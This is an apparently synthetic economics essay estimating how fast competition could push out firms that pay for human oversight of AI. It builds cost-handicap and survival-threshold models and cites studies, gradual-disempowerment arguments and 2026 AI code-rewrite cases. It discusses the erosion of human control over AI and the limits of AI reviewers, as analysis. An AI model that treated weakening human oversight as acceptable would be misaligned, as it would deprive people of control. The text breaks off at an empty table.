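# How fast market competition would eliminate firms that keep costly human oversight of AI

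## The claim that competition will eliminate firms with human oversight

Human oversight of AI means having people review, approve or be able to stop what a firm's AI systems do. It costs money because reviewers draw salaries, and it slows work when systems have to wait for approval. Many writers on AI risk expect firms with human oversight to lose to firms without it. If they are right, a company cannot protect the public for long by keeping oversight, because its customers will gradually move to companies without it.

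*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. It argues that as AI systems come to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources, firms will feel pressure to hand over authority as well as routine work. A company that keeps strict human oversight would likely suffer a "significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps large enough to make it uncompetitive. The claim is unhedged in the executive summary, where those who give in to the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually displace those who resist it. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour at all, given its speed and scale. This concern is about whether oversight works, so it would apply even to a monopolist.

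In their section on the economy, Kulveit and colleagues describe the direction of change but not its speed. They do not estimate how large the disadvantage would be, how fast a firm with that disadvantage would lose customers, or when it would close. The section's only chart is about wages, and it shows a stylised model in which the share of tasks still done by people falls to zero over a fixed period. The lay summary of the version for a 2025 machine-learning conference, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, also uses the word "eventually".

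Much of the rest of their argument depends on speed. They expect AI to advance faster than regulators can respond, and they expect companies that replace people with AI to use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion. If firms with human oversight decline over fifty years, legislatures have time to require oversight at every competitor, and engineers have time to make it cheaper. If the decline takes three years and a government needs just as long to pass and apply a rule, few of those firms will be left to protect.

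### Two firms, one with reviewers

In an invented market, two companies, Alder and Birch, settle insurance claims with the same AI system. Each settles a million claims a year at $12 per claim, so each has a market share, or share of total sales, of one half. Birch lets the system pay or refuse claims on its own and spends $10 million a year, so its unit cost, which is total cost divided by output, is $10. Alder also spends $1.3 million a year on people who check the system's decisions. The mistakes they catch save $0.3 million, so Alder spends $11 million in all and has a unit cost of $11.

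The oversight handicap is the percentage by which oversight, net of its benefits, raises a firm's total unit cost above that of an otherwise equal rival without it. Alder's handicap is therefore 10%. Because the handicap is measured against total cost, reviewers who double the cost of a step that accounts for 2% of a firm's spending create a handicap of 2%, not 100%. Because it is net of benefits, a firm whose reviewers prevent enough expensive errors has no handicap.

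Productivity is output per unit of input. If Alder and Birch pay the same prices for staff and computing, Alder's higher unit cost means that it is less productive, settling about 9% fewer claims per dollar than Birch. This matters because much of the evidence on how firms fare against more efficient rivals concerns productivity rather than cost.

The figures of 10% and 9% describe the same gap, each with a different firm as the base. Economists use natural logarithms so that the size of the gap doesn't depend on which firm comes first. The logarithm of 11/10 is 0.095, and the logarithm of 10/11 is −0.095. A log point is a difference of 1 in natural logarithms, so Alder's disadvantage is 0.095 log points. Small gaps in log points are close to percentages (0.10 is about 10%), but a gap of 0.69 log points is a doubling.

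Alder's extra dollar is a one-sided cost, which some competitors in a market bear and others do not. The claim about competition and oversight concerns costs of this kind. If a new law required Birch to hire the same reviewers, the dollar would become a common cost, which every competitor bears. Prices might rise and customers might buy less, but neither firm would gain an advantage over the other.

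At a price of $12, Alder still earns a dollar on every claim, so nothing forces it to close. Birch earns two dollars. If Birch pays the extra dollar to its owners, Alder may notice nothing for years. Birch might instead cut its price to $11.50 and draw customers away. If it cuts to $10.50 and Alder matches that price, Alder loses 50 cents on each claim and lives on its reserves until they run out. The exit rate is the share of firms or plants that close in a given period. If six of a hundred firms like Alder close during a year, the exit rate is 6% a year. The 10% handicap alone doesn't determine the exit rate or how fast customers leave.

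Suppose Alder's market share falls from 50% to 5%, and Birch has the rest of the market. Birch's sales go from equal to Alder's to 19 times as large. If that takes fifty years at a steady pace, Birch's sales have to grow about 6% a year faster than Alder's. If it takes three years, they have to multiply by about 2.7 relative to Alder's every year. A modest, persistent cost advantage might plausibly produce the slower decline. The faster one requires customers to switch almost at once and a rival with the capacity to serve them.

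### Four ways for overseen production to shrink

Suppose people now check half of all insurance claims and in ten years they check a quarter. This fall could happen in several ways.

- **Lost sales.** Alder keeps its reviewers and stays open, but customers move to Birch.
- **Closure.** Alder runs out of money and shuts.
- **Entry.** A new company, Cedar, opens without reviewers and wins new customers. Alder may sell as much as before, but its sales are now a smaller part of a larger market.
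- **Abandonment.** Alder dismisses its reviewers and carries on with the same customers.

Market selection is change in the make-up of an industry that occurs because some firms grow while others shrink or close. It does not include firms changing their own practices, so competition selects against firms with human oversight only when they lose sales or close. *Selection and the Evolution of Industry* (Jovanovic, 1982) presents a standard theory built around these two outcomes. Firms in the model do not know at the start how efficient they are. They learn by operating, and then the efficient ones grow and survive while the inefficient ones decline and fail. *A Baseline Model of Industry Evolution* (Winter, Kaniovski and Dosi) combines lasting differences between firms with unequal growth and adds a continuing flow of entrants, which makes it closer to an industry that Cedar can enter at any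 time.

Firms can close and drop oversight at very different speeds. Alder closes only after its money has gone, and its owners may put in more, but it can dismiss its reviewers in an afternoon. Evidence that high-cost firms take decades to disappear would therefore not show that firms will be slow to drop oversight, and closure statistics omit firms that drop it and prosper. The two are still linked, because managers may drop oversight for fear that rivals will ruin them if they keep it, and the rate of selection determines how soon that would happen. Where selection is slow, a manager who wants to keep the reviewers can do so for some time.

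Kulveit and colleagues do not separate these processes. They describe abandonment when they write about pressure on firms to delegate authority to AI, and selection when they write about an overseen company becoming uncompetitive. They also expect investors to direct capital towards AI-driven businesses that can expand quickly, which would speed up both entry and the growth of existing rivals. A reader can accept one of these predictions and doubt another. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, emphasizes adoption most. He argues that nations, firms and individuals compete, and he sees no easy way to stop them from using AI where it does a job better. Such adoption could happen without any overseen firm going bankrupt.

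### The older argument about selection

Economists were debating whether competition eliminates costly practices long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) asked how economists could predict the behaviour of industries when managers cannot foresee the results of their decisions. He answered that firms that actually make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one road. Soon only that road has any traffic, even though no traveller has changed course.

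One of Alchian's examples closely resembles the case of oversight. Wages rise, and every businessman tells interviewers that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than the others and a better chance of survival. As higher-cost firms fail, the average surviving firm uses less labour, although no individual firm has changed. If the labour is human reviewers, this is the selection half of the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Alchian dealt separately with imitation, in which firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and this is the category that covers firms abandoning oversight.

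Two details of his argument weaken the case for a quick end to oversight. First, Alchian held that a firm's survival depends on its overall position against its actual competitors, not against perfect ones. Alder's reviewers make it a dollar a claim more expensive to run than an otherwise identical firm, but real rivals are seldom identical. If Birch wasted two dollars a claim through bad purchasing, Alder would have lower costs even with its reviewers. Second, Alchian wrote that different firms will come to dominate if new conditions last "very long" (his quotation marks). He did not say how long that is, though in his example of drivers leaving Chicago, it depends on the size of their petrol tanks.

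Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in a 1953 essay on method. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, reproduces the central passage. Friedman reasoned that a business whose habits happen to maximise its returns will prosper and gain the means to expand, while other businesses will lose resources and can continue only if somebody outside supplies more. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, even if no manager does so deliberately. Alchian had claimed only that relatively better firms win, but Friedman's argument requires selection strong enough to leave something close to the best possible practice. Under Friedman's exception for outside money, a firm that loses money by keeping human reviewers can survive for as long as its backers are willing to pay for them.

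Sidney Winter examined Friedman's reasoning in a Yale dissertation, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He built simple formal models of an industry in which firms follow various rules of behaviour, and asked whether selection would produce the result Friedman expected. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalled that the answer depended on assumptions about several key issues Friedman had not mentioned. In *Competition and Selection* (1987), he described the survival argument as a "crutch" that economists use to support theories they hold on other grounds.

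Winter did not deny that selection happens, but he argued that anyone who relies on it has to show that the conditions for it hold and that it is strong enough to produce the result. For Alder and Birch, this means asking whether Birch uses its extra profit to expand, whether customers respond to a lower price, and whether Alder's disadvantage lasts or Alder finds a dollar of savings elsewhere. If the answers are unfavourable to Birch, the cost gap can have little effect on market shares.

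Even where competition favours firms without human oversight, it may eliminate the others slowly. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* criticises arguments like Friedman's in general because they work only if adjustment is fast, and firms take time to start, fail and reorganise. It cites models by Carroll and Harrison (1994) in which each organisation's characteristics stay fixed and the intensity of competition depends on how many organisations there are. The simulated populations took a very long time to settle, and in many runs the weaker strategy survived permanently because it had become established early. An established firm with human reviewers is in roughly the same position when a rival without them enters the market.

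Chance slows the process further and makes it harder to observe. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the players draw level. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years. A firm may likewise survive for decades through luck, so the long life of an overseen company is weak evidence that its oversight costs nothing. In the same special issue of *Strategy Science*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens model luck that persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the best results in their model come more from luck than from skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

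These models show that selection can be slow or misdirected, but not that it usually is. None of them estimates how long a firm with a 10% cost disadvantage would survive. Estimating that requires records of real firms and an estimate of how much oversight adds to their costs.

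## How much human oversight adds to a firm's costs

A firm's oversight handicap combines two costs and two benefits, all per unit of output:

oversight handicap = (review labour + cost of delay − losses avoided − price premium) ÷ unit cost of a rival without oversight

Review labour is the pay of the people who check the AI system's work. Delay costs money when finished work waits for their approval. Losses avoided are the refunds, repairs, lawsuits and lost sales that the firm would suffer without reviewers. The price premium is the extra amount customers pay because a person checked the work, and it is subtracted from the total because extra revenue offsets expense. Alder, the claims company with reviewers, has no delay and no premium, so its 10% handicap is review labour minus losses avoided.

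The formula should include only losses that the firm itself would bear. If Alder's reviewers overturn a wrongful refusal that the customer would never have contested, they help the customer but save Alder nothing.

### The effect of cheaper AI

Suppose an AI system does a task for $20 and a person reviews the result for $10. Oversight then adds 50% to the cost of the task. If the AI cost falls to $2 and review stays at $10, the reviewed task costs $12, six times as much as the unreviewed one.

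Most firms have many other expenses, though. Put the same task in a firm that spends a further $80 per unit on materials, rent, sales staff and so on. Before the AI price falls, the firm spends $110 against a rival's $100, a handicap of 10%. Afterwards it spends $92 against $82, which is about 12%. Even free AI would raise the handicap only to 12.5%, or $10 of review on top of $80 of other costs. The figures change a great deal in firms that spend little on anything but AI:

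| Other costs per unit | Handicap with AI at $20 | Handicap with AI at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 10% | 12% |
| $20 | 25% | 45% |
| $5 | 40% | 143% |
| $0 | 50% | 500% |

A $10 review at least triples a firm's unit cost only if all its other costs, including the AI work, come to $5 or less per unit. Few firms have costs that low today, but a company that sells AI-written text or code with hardly any staff might.

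The 12% figure also assumes that the firm keeps buying the same amount of AI work, but cheap AI encourages firms to buy more. If the firm ran ten of these tasks per unit and a person reviewed each one, it would spend $20 on AI, $100 on review and $80 on everything else. Its total of $200 per unit would be twice the $100 that a rival without reviewers would spend.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the gap between falling AI costs and review costs that are slower to fall. In the model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost of verifying a task is the reviewer's wage times the time an error takes to appear, divided by the reviewer's experience. That time may be milliseconds for a coding error or years for a bad venture capital investment. Experienced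 reviewers work faster but are paid more, so verification becomes more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy AI without checking it wherever automation is cheap and verification costs more than the firm is willing to spend. The firm keeps the gains, while much of the harm falls on others. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much oversight adds to costs in any real industry. They are also pessimistic about verification partly because of how they define it. Once a check becomes measurable, as an automated software test is, they reclassify it as execution, so "verification" covers only what machines cannot yet do. But a firm still saves money when such a test replaces an hour of human reading.

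### Time spent reviewing code

Software offers unusually direct evidence on how much labour review takes, because programmers were reviewing one another's work long before AI wrote much code. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before merging it into the main program.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. The median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week. The average across all staff is probably lower, because the researchers invited only people who had recently commented on code. The hours also include time spent reviewing code written by people rather than AI.

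These hours allow a rough estimate of how much review raises a firm's costs. If developers spend 20% of their time on review and their pay makes up half of a software company's costs, review takes $10 of every $100 the company spends. A rival that skipped review would spend $90, so the company's costs are 11% higher, before counting any benefits of review. If AI doubled the amount of code at almost no cost and people still read all of it, the company's costs would be 22% higher than the rival's.

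Reviewers seem to be reading less carefully. In the survey, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of changes had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. Oversized changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Reviews that fell short of the thoroughness respondents wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Hours worked may therefore understate what full review would cost and overstate how much protection the company gets. Practice varies widely between organisations. Newman and colleagues cite rules at the company StrongDM that forbid human review of code, and guidelines from the Debian software project that require it for every change.

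In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 respondents ranked eight review activities by how long they spent on each, with 1 meaning the most time. Running the code to see what it does had an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes and 4.91 for AI-written ones. These ranks don't show whether total hours rose, but running code takes longer than glancing over it. The burden of review can also fall on people who gain little from the AI. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of surveyed reviewers described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a problem, and 25.9% called it a major one.

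The cost of delay is harder to estimate. One developer told Newman and colleagues that writing five changes a day was possible, but that answering review comments and rebuilding the software slowed the work. If waiting only ties up money, it costs little. At 10% annual interest, holding $100 of finished work for a week costs about 19 cents. But a month's delay to a product that would earn $1 million a month could cost the full $1 million if rivals take those sales. Where customers expect an answer within seconds, as in live chat, no firm can have a person approve every reply at a reasonable cost.

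### The software rewrites of 2026

Bun is a widely used tool for running programs written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate it into the programming language Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the AI bill at about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges outside developers. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do it by hand. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he was describing his employer's product.

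The change added about a million lines, and Sumner did not have people read it line by line. For each AI agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewing agents saw only the proposed change, without the writing agent's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. A test suite with more than a million checks had to pass before he merged the new version. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and correcting the process when it failed.

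Assuming eight-hour days at $100 an hour, Sumner's eleven days of work cost $8,800, about 5% of the AI bill. If people had instead read every new line, at an assumed 300 lines an hour, the work would have taken about 3,400 hours and cost roughly $340,000 at the same hourly rate, twice the AI bill. Ten full-time readers would have needed more than eight weeks to finish. Keeping pace with the agents' peak speed of 1,300 lines a minute would have required 260 readers.

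Full human reading would therefore have nearly tripled the project's cost, to a little over $500,000. Three engineers working by hand for a year at the same rate would have cost about $600,000, so the reading would have used up about four-fifths of the saving from AI. A firm in this position can still gain from adopting AI while keeping thorough review, but much less than a rival that relies on tests and AI reviewers.

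GitHub, which hosts software projects, rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code. In GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before AI agents. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) notes that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. At $100 an hour, one engineer's time over that period costs $58,000, about half of the AI bill and a much larger share than for Bun.

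That comparison may leave out other people's time. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines, and reading them all at 300 lines an hour would take more than four times the hours one engineer works in 14.5 weeks. If colleagues did much of the human review, their pay would be added to the $58,000.

Engineers on a third project had even less time to read the code. OpenAI reports that three of its engineers, directing its Codex agent, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months and ended up with about a million lines of code. Reading that much code would take about 3,300 hours. Three people working full time for five months have about 2,600 hours in total, and these three were also directing the agents.

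### Ways to make review cheaper

Oversight can cover a sample of a firm's AI-assisted work rather than all of it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI-assisted work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If those people could not, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on the work until they could.

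If a fraction *f* of all pieces would fail such an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find no failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits a quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, assuming failures are independent. This calculation does not depend on how much work the company produces, so the company need not run more audits when AI multiplies its output. If each audit took 40 hours of staff time, 17 of them would use about 0.3% of the working hours of 500 engineers. A company with ten engineers would use about 14% of their hours, so this kind of oversight is a much smaller burden for large firms.

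Checking a sample of an AI system's work is a poor way to catch rare, disastrous mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if the system fails 5% of the time, a firm needs 90 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails once in 10,000 pieces of work, the same formula gives about 46,000 audits. A claims company could use samples to find out whether its system is generally reliable, but a firm that a single mistake could ruin would want someone to check each risky decision.

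Reviewers can also concentrate on the cases most likely to be wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as focusing on borderline grades. The workshops were small and did not measure savings, but they suggest that the most expensive form of oversight isn't always the most effective.

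AI can do part of the reviewing, as it did for Bun. Of the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who did not, perhaps because people with the longest queues are the most likely to seek help. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work, in which case a firm would be paying for reviews that make it wrongly confident in that work.

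All these savings come from having people review less of the AI's work. The handicap on a project may be a few percent for a company with one engineer watching 64 agents and close to 200% for a company with ten people reading every line, though both have human oversight. Estimates of the handicap therefore mean little unless they specify how thorough the oversight is.

### What review is worth to the firm

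Review pays for itself when the errors it catches would have cost the firm more than the reviewers do. Suppose the AI makes an error in 1% of tasks, and a $10 review of each task catches half of those errors. Reviewers then catch one error in every 200 tasks, at a cost of $2,000, so review pays for itself only if the average error would cost the firm at least $2,000. If tired reviewers catch only a quarter of errors, the threshold doubles to $4,000.

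The Bun rewrite gives a rough idea of the threshold in software. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, or things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and says his team has fixed them all. If people had read all the code and caught every regression, the reading would have cost almost $18,000 per regression. At that price, many software companies would rather fix faults afterwards, provided the faults are minor and customers report them quickly. A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described a more worrying case, in which an AI system fixed one problem but introduced another that affected how almost everybody views their mail. The team noticed only after merging the change.

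Managers rate human review highly when they don't have to pay for it. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) ran an experiment in mid-2026 with managers from 1,435 firms, as part of a regular survey of German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Each manager imagined a lasting need for extra capacity. Of the managers, 730 were randomly assigned to read about standardised tasks such as data maintenance, and the other 705 read about tasks that require professional judgement. They then rated how important it was to have a person critically review the AI's results, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important).

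The average rating was 4.32 for standardised tasks and about 0.15 higher for complex ones. Managers whose firms used more types of AI application gave slightly higher ratings, so there is no sign that experience with AI had made them indifferent to review. But the question included no cost, so a manager who answered 5 might still dismiss the reviewers to save a tenth of the firm's spending. Rost and Stephany also caution that their results are stated choices in a hypothetical situation.

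In an experiment with real money, buyers showed no attachment to human involvement. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports on a market for simple computer games with 1,025 American participants across three studies. People designed some of the games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent over three rounds, testing the game as they went. An AI system designed the others alone, from a single prompt and with no chance to test them. Buyers tried each game and stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it instead of a plain version. A random draw then set the price, so they had no reason to understate what the game was worth to them.

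In the study where the same people made and bought games, buyers offered an average of $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones. A separate group of buyers also offered less for games by professional designers than for the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed a game made no clear difference. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games when they did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did.

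These results cast doubt on the assumption that customers will pay extra just because a person took part. They are less informative about oversight, because the people in the experiment designed games rather than checking them for dangerous errors. Buyers can also judge a game by playing it for a minute, but they can't easily tell whether a medical diagnosis or a set of audited accounts is right, so they have more reason to pay for a careful check of those.

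### Where the handicap may be zero or negative

Alder would have no handicap if its reviewers saved the $1.30 a claim that they cost, instead of $0.30. If they saved more than that, Alder could keep them and still charge less than Birch. Savings this large are most plausible where mistakes are expensive, the firm has to pay for them, and a small number of reviewers can find most of them. A legal duty to review would also remove the handicap, because Birch would then have to pay for reviewers too.

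Catalini and colleagues argue that checking AI work will give firms a competitive advantage. As AI makes output cheap, they expect profits to go to firms that can certify results and accept liability for them. A claims company that promised to compensate customers for every wrong decision would have a strong reason to employ reviewers, and customers might pay for the promise even if they didn't care who did the checking. This prediction depends on customers being able to tell a sound guarantee from an empty one.

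Oversight that adds nothing to a firm's costs on average can still leave it with a 10% handicap in most years. Suppose Alder's reviewers, besides the $0.3 million they already save, prevent a disaster that would cost $50 million and has a 2% chance of happening each year. That is worth another $1 million a year on average, which brings the handicap to zero. But 82% of firms like Birch would go ten years without the disaster, and they could undercut Alder the whole time. An insurer could remove this advantage by charging Birch $1 million a year to cover the risk, which would give both firms a unit cost of $11.

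## Profit margins, price rises and the cost a firm cannot survive

A firm with revenue of $100 and costs of $92 makes a profit of $8. If human oversight raises its costs by about 8.7% (8 divided by 92) and it cannot raise its price, it makes no profit. For a firm whose profit margin (profit as a share of revenue) is *m*, the cost increase that removes all profit is *m*/(1 − *m*), which is about 5.3% at a margin of 5% and 33% at a margin of 25%.

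A firm cannot raise its price when customers see its product as identical to its rivals' and would leave if it charged any more. The calculation also assumes that rivals do not change their prices. If they cut prices by 3% and the firm had to match them, its revenue would fall to $97, and a cost increase of 5.4% would be enough to eliminate its profit.

### Firms that can raise their prices

Most firms can charge a little more than their rivals and keep some customers, because they differ in location, service or reputation. The elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage of unit sales that a firm loses when it raises its price by 1% and its rivals do not. Economists often assume that this number, *e*, is the same at every price. If so, the firm makes the most money by charging *e*/(*e* − 1) times its variable cost per unit, which covers only the costs that rise with output.

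With *e* = 5, the best price is 1.25 times variable cost. Of every $100 in revenue, $80 covers variable costs and $20 is variable profit, which has to pay for fixed costs such as rent before the owners receive anything.

Now suppose oversight raises the firm's variable cost by a proportion *h*, and no rival bears this cost. The effects follow in order:

- The firm's best price rises by the same proportion, so it multiplies by (1 + *h*).
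- Its unit sales multiply by (1 + *h*)^(−*e*).
- Its revenue, which is price times units, multiplies by (1 + *h*)^(1 − *e*).
- Its variable profit is always 1/*e* of revenue, so it shrinks by the same factor as revenue.

The firm fails when its variable profit no longer covers its fixed costs. If its net margin was *m* before the cost increase, fixed costs took 1/*e* − *m* of its original revenue. It therefore breaks even when

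(1/*e*) × (1 + *h*)^(1 − *e*) = 1/*e* − *m*

and solving for *h* gives the survival threshold:

*h* = (1 − *e* × *m*)^(−1/(*e* − 1)) − 1

When *e* = 5, a firm with a net margin of 5% has fixed costs of $15. If its variable cost rises by about 7.5%, its variable profit falls from $20 to $15 and its net profit reaches zero. With a net margin of 8%, fixed costs are $12, and net profit reaches zero when variable cost rises by about 13.6%.

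| Rise in variable cost | Remaining revenue | Profit if it was $5 | Profit if it was $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $5.0 | $8.0 |
| 5% | $82 | $1.5 | $4.5 |
| 7.5% | $75 | $0.0 | $3.0 |
| 10% | $68 | −$1.3 | $1.7 |
| 13.6% | $60 | −$3.0 | $0.0 |
| 20% | $48 | −$5.4 | −$2.4 |

Below the threshold, the firm shrinks to a new size and stays there. If its profit was $8 and its variable cost rises by 10%, it loses about a third of its revenue but still makes money. The remaining customers like its product enough to pay the higher price, and nothing in the model drives them away later. The formula gives the firm's new size but not how long it takes to reach it. It also assumes rivals do not use their higher profits to cut prices or improve their products. If they do, the firm shrinks further.

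These thresholds are percentages of variable cost, whereas the oversight handicap is a percentage difference in total cost. For the firm with a 5% margin, the threshold is 7.5% of its $80 variable cost, or $6, which is a handicap of 6.3% on its total cost of $95. For the firm with an 8% margin, the threshold is a handicap of 11.8%. A 10% handicap like that of Alder, the claims company with reviewers, would therefore put the first firm out of business but leave the second operating with about 65% of its former revenue.

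Being able to raise its price helps a firm surprisingly little, lifting the largest handicap it can survive from 5.3% to 6.3% at a 5% margin and from 8.7% to 11.8% at an 8% margin. *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing* (Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker, 2020) derives that when a monopolist's costs rise slightly, its profit falls by the full amount of the extra cost, because the gain from charging more is cancelled out by the sales it loses. The same reasoning applies to a firm that alone bears a cost, since it would already have been charging a higher price if that raised its profit. In the example, a 1% rise in variable cost reduces profit by 80 cents if the firm keeps its old price and by 78 cents if it chooses the best new one. The difference grows for larger increases, because the firm no longer pays the extra cost on customers who have left.

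The value of *e* affects lost revenue more than survival. Ganapati and colleagues estimate that plants in the six industries they studied charged about 15% more than marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. In the constant-elasticity model, that markup implies an *e* of about 7.7. A 5% rise in variable cost would then remove 28% of revenue instead of 18%, but the survival threshold for a firm with a 5% margin would still be about 7.5%.

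Some oversight, such as a fixed number of random audits each quarter, costs the same however much a firm sells. In the model, a firm's best price depends only on variable cost, so the firm has no reason to charge more to cover the audits. It must pay for them out of profit, and a firm with $5 of profit can spend at most $5 on them.

Customers' preferences can also keep a high-cost firm in business. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, model an industry in which firms differ both in unit cost and in how much customers like their products. A firm's profitability index is the extra amount customers would pay for its version of the product minus its unit cost, and firms whose index is below a certain level close. A firm that spends a dollar more per unit on human review can therefore offset that cost if customers will pay a dollar more for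 its product.

Foster and colleagues tested the idea on producers of eleven simple goods, including concrete, bread and sugar. Less efficient producers were more likely to close, but differences in demand affected survival more than differences in efficiency did. A claims company with loyal customers might therefore keep its reviewers and outlast a cheaper rival, even if that loyalty has nothing to do with oversight.

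### One-sided and common costs

Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that a firm recovers by charging higher prices. It is usually lower when a firm's costs rise more than its rivals' costs, because customers can switch to rivals whose prices have risen less. If every competitor faces the same increase, as when the minimum wage rises for every restaurant in a town, customers have less to gain by switching.

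The model by Foster and colleagues uses a straight-line demand curve, so customers become more sensitive to price as the price rises, and firms absorb part of any cost increase. When one firm's unit cost rises by a dollar, its most profitable price rises by 50 cents. When every firm's does, the average price rises by more than 50 cents, and by almost the full dollar if the products are close substitutes.

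Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings (2018), in *International Shocks, Variable Markups and Domestic Prices*, estimated how Belgian manufacturers responded to their own costs and to their rivals' prices between 1995 and 2007. They used cost changes that came from each firm's imported materials, because accounts measure costs imprecisely and competing firms set their prices at the same time, which makes simple correlations misleading. Firms in the same industry buy from different countries, so a foreign price rise can raise one firm's costs but not a competitor's. To isolate changes in rivals' prices, they used the rivals' import costs, exchange rates, and the prices that exporters in the euro area charged outside Belgium.

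A firm whose own costs rose by 10% raised its price by about 6% if its rivals' prices stayed the same. If rivals raised their prices by 10% and the firm's own costs did not change, it raised its price by 4% to 5%.

These two responses can add up to full pass-through of a shared cost. Suppose a firm raises its price by 6% when its own costs rise by 10%, and by 4% when its rivals' prices rise by 10%. If every firm's costs rise by 10%, each firm first raises its price by 6%. It then adds 2.4% in response to its rivals' increases, about 1% in response to their second increases, and so on until every price has risen by 10% and relative prices are unchanged.

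If Alder's costs alone rise by 10%, the same responses raise Alder's price by about 7% and the price at Birch, its rival without reviewers, by about 3%. Birch then earns more on each claim because its costs have not changed.

Firms with fewer than 100 employees passed on nearly all of an increase in their own costs and hardly responded to rivals' prices. Larger firms passed on about half of their own cost increases. Amiti and colleagues explain that large firms have high markups, which they can cut to protect their market share, while small firms have little markup to cut. A small firm that pays for human reviewers would thus probably lose customers because of its higher price. A large one would keep more of its customers but earn less from each, so its profits could fall without much loss of market share.

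The energy costs that Ganapati and colleagues studied are closer to a common cost. Their data cover US plants that made boxes, bread, cement, concrete, gasoline and plywood between 1972 and 1997. They did not know what each plant paid for energy, so they predicted it in two ways. One method used the fuels that power stations burned in each state, because electricity became more expensive in states that depended on natural gas when the national gas price rose. The other used the mix of fuels and electricity in each industry. They then compared the resulting changes in plants' marginal costs with changes in the plants' prices.

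On average, a $1 increase in marginal cost raised prices by about 70 cents. The figure ranged from 36 cents for gasoline to $1.78 for cement, although the gasoline estimate is statistically weak. Prices can rise by more than costs where few firms compete. A cost increase that affects all of them leads them all to produce less, which raises the price much as an agreement to cut output would.

Firms that pass on 70% of a cost increase lose more than the remaining 30%, because higher prices also reduce sales. In the concrete industry, prices rose by 78 cents for each extra dollar of cost. Given the study's estimates of markups and demand, each extra dollar would reduce profits by about 59 cents for every unit that firms originally sold.

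Comparing the two studies does not confirm that firms pass on common costs more fully than costs they face alone. The American plants raised their prices by about 5% to 7% when energy prices raised their marginal costs by 10%, much like the Belgian firms facing costs of their own. But the studies cover different countries, periods and products, and an energy shock does not hit every competitor equally. The Belgian firms' response to their rivals' prices is stronger evidence, although full pass-through of a common cost is calculated from that response rather than observed directly.

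### Profit margins by industry

NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026), compiled by Aswath Damodaran, gives margins for listed American companies as of January 2026. Operating profit is profit before interest and tax, and net profit is profit after both. The cost increase that would eliminate a firm's profit lies between the levels these two margins imply, because a firm with falling profits pays less tax but still owes its lenders interest. The last column of the table applies the fixed-price formula to both margins.

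| Industry | Net margin | Operating margin | Cost increase that removes all profit |
|---|---|---|---|
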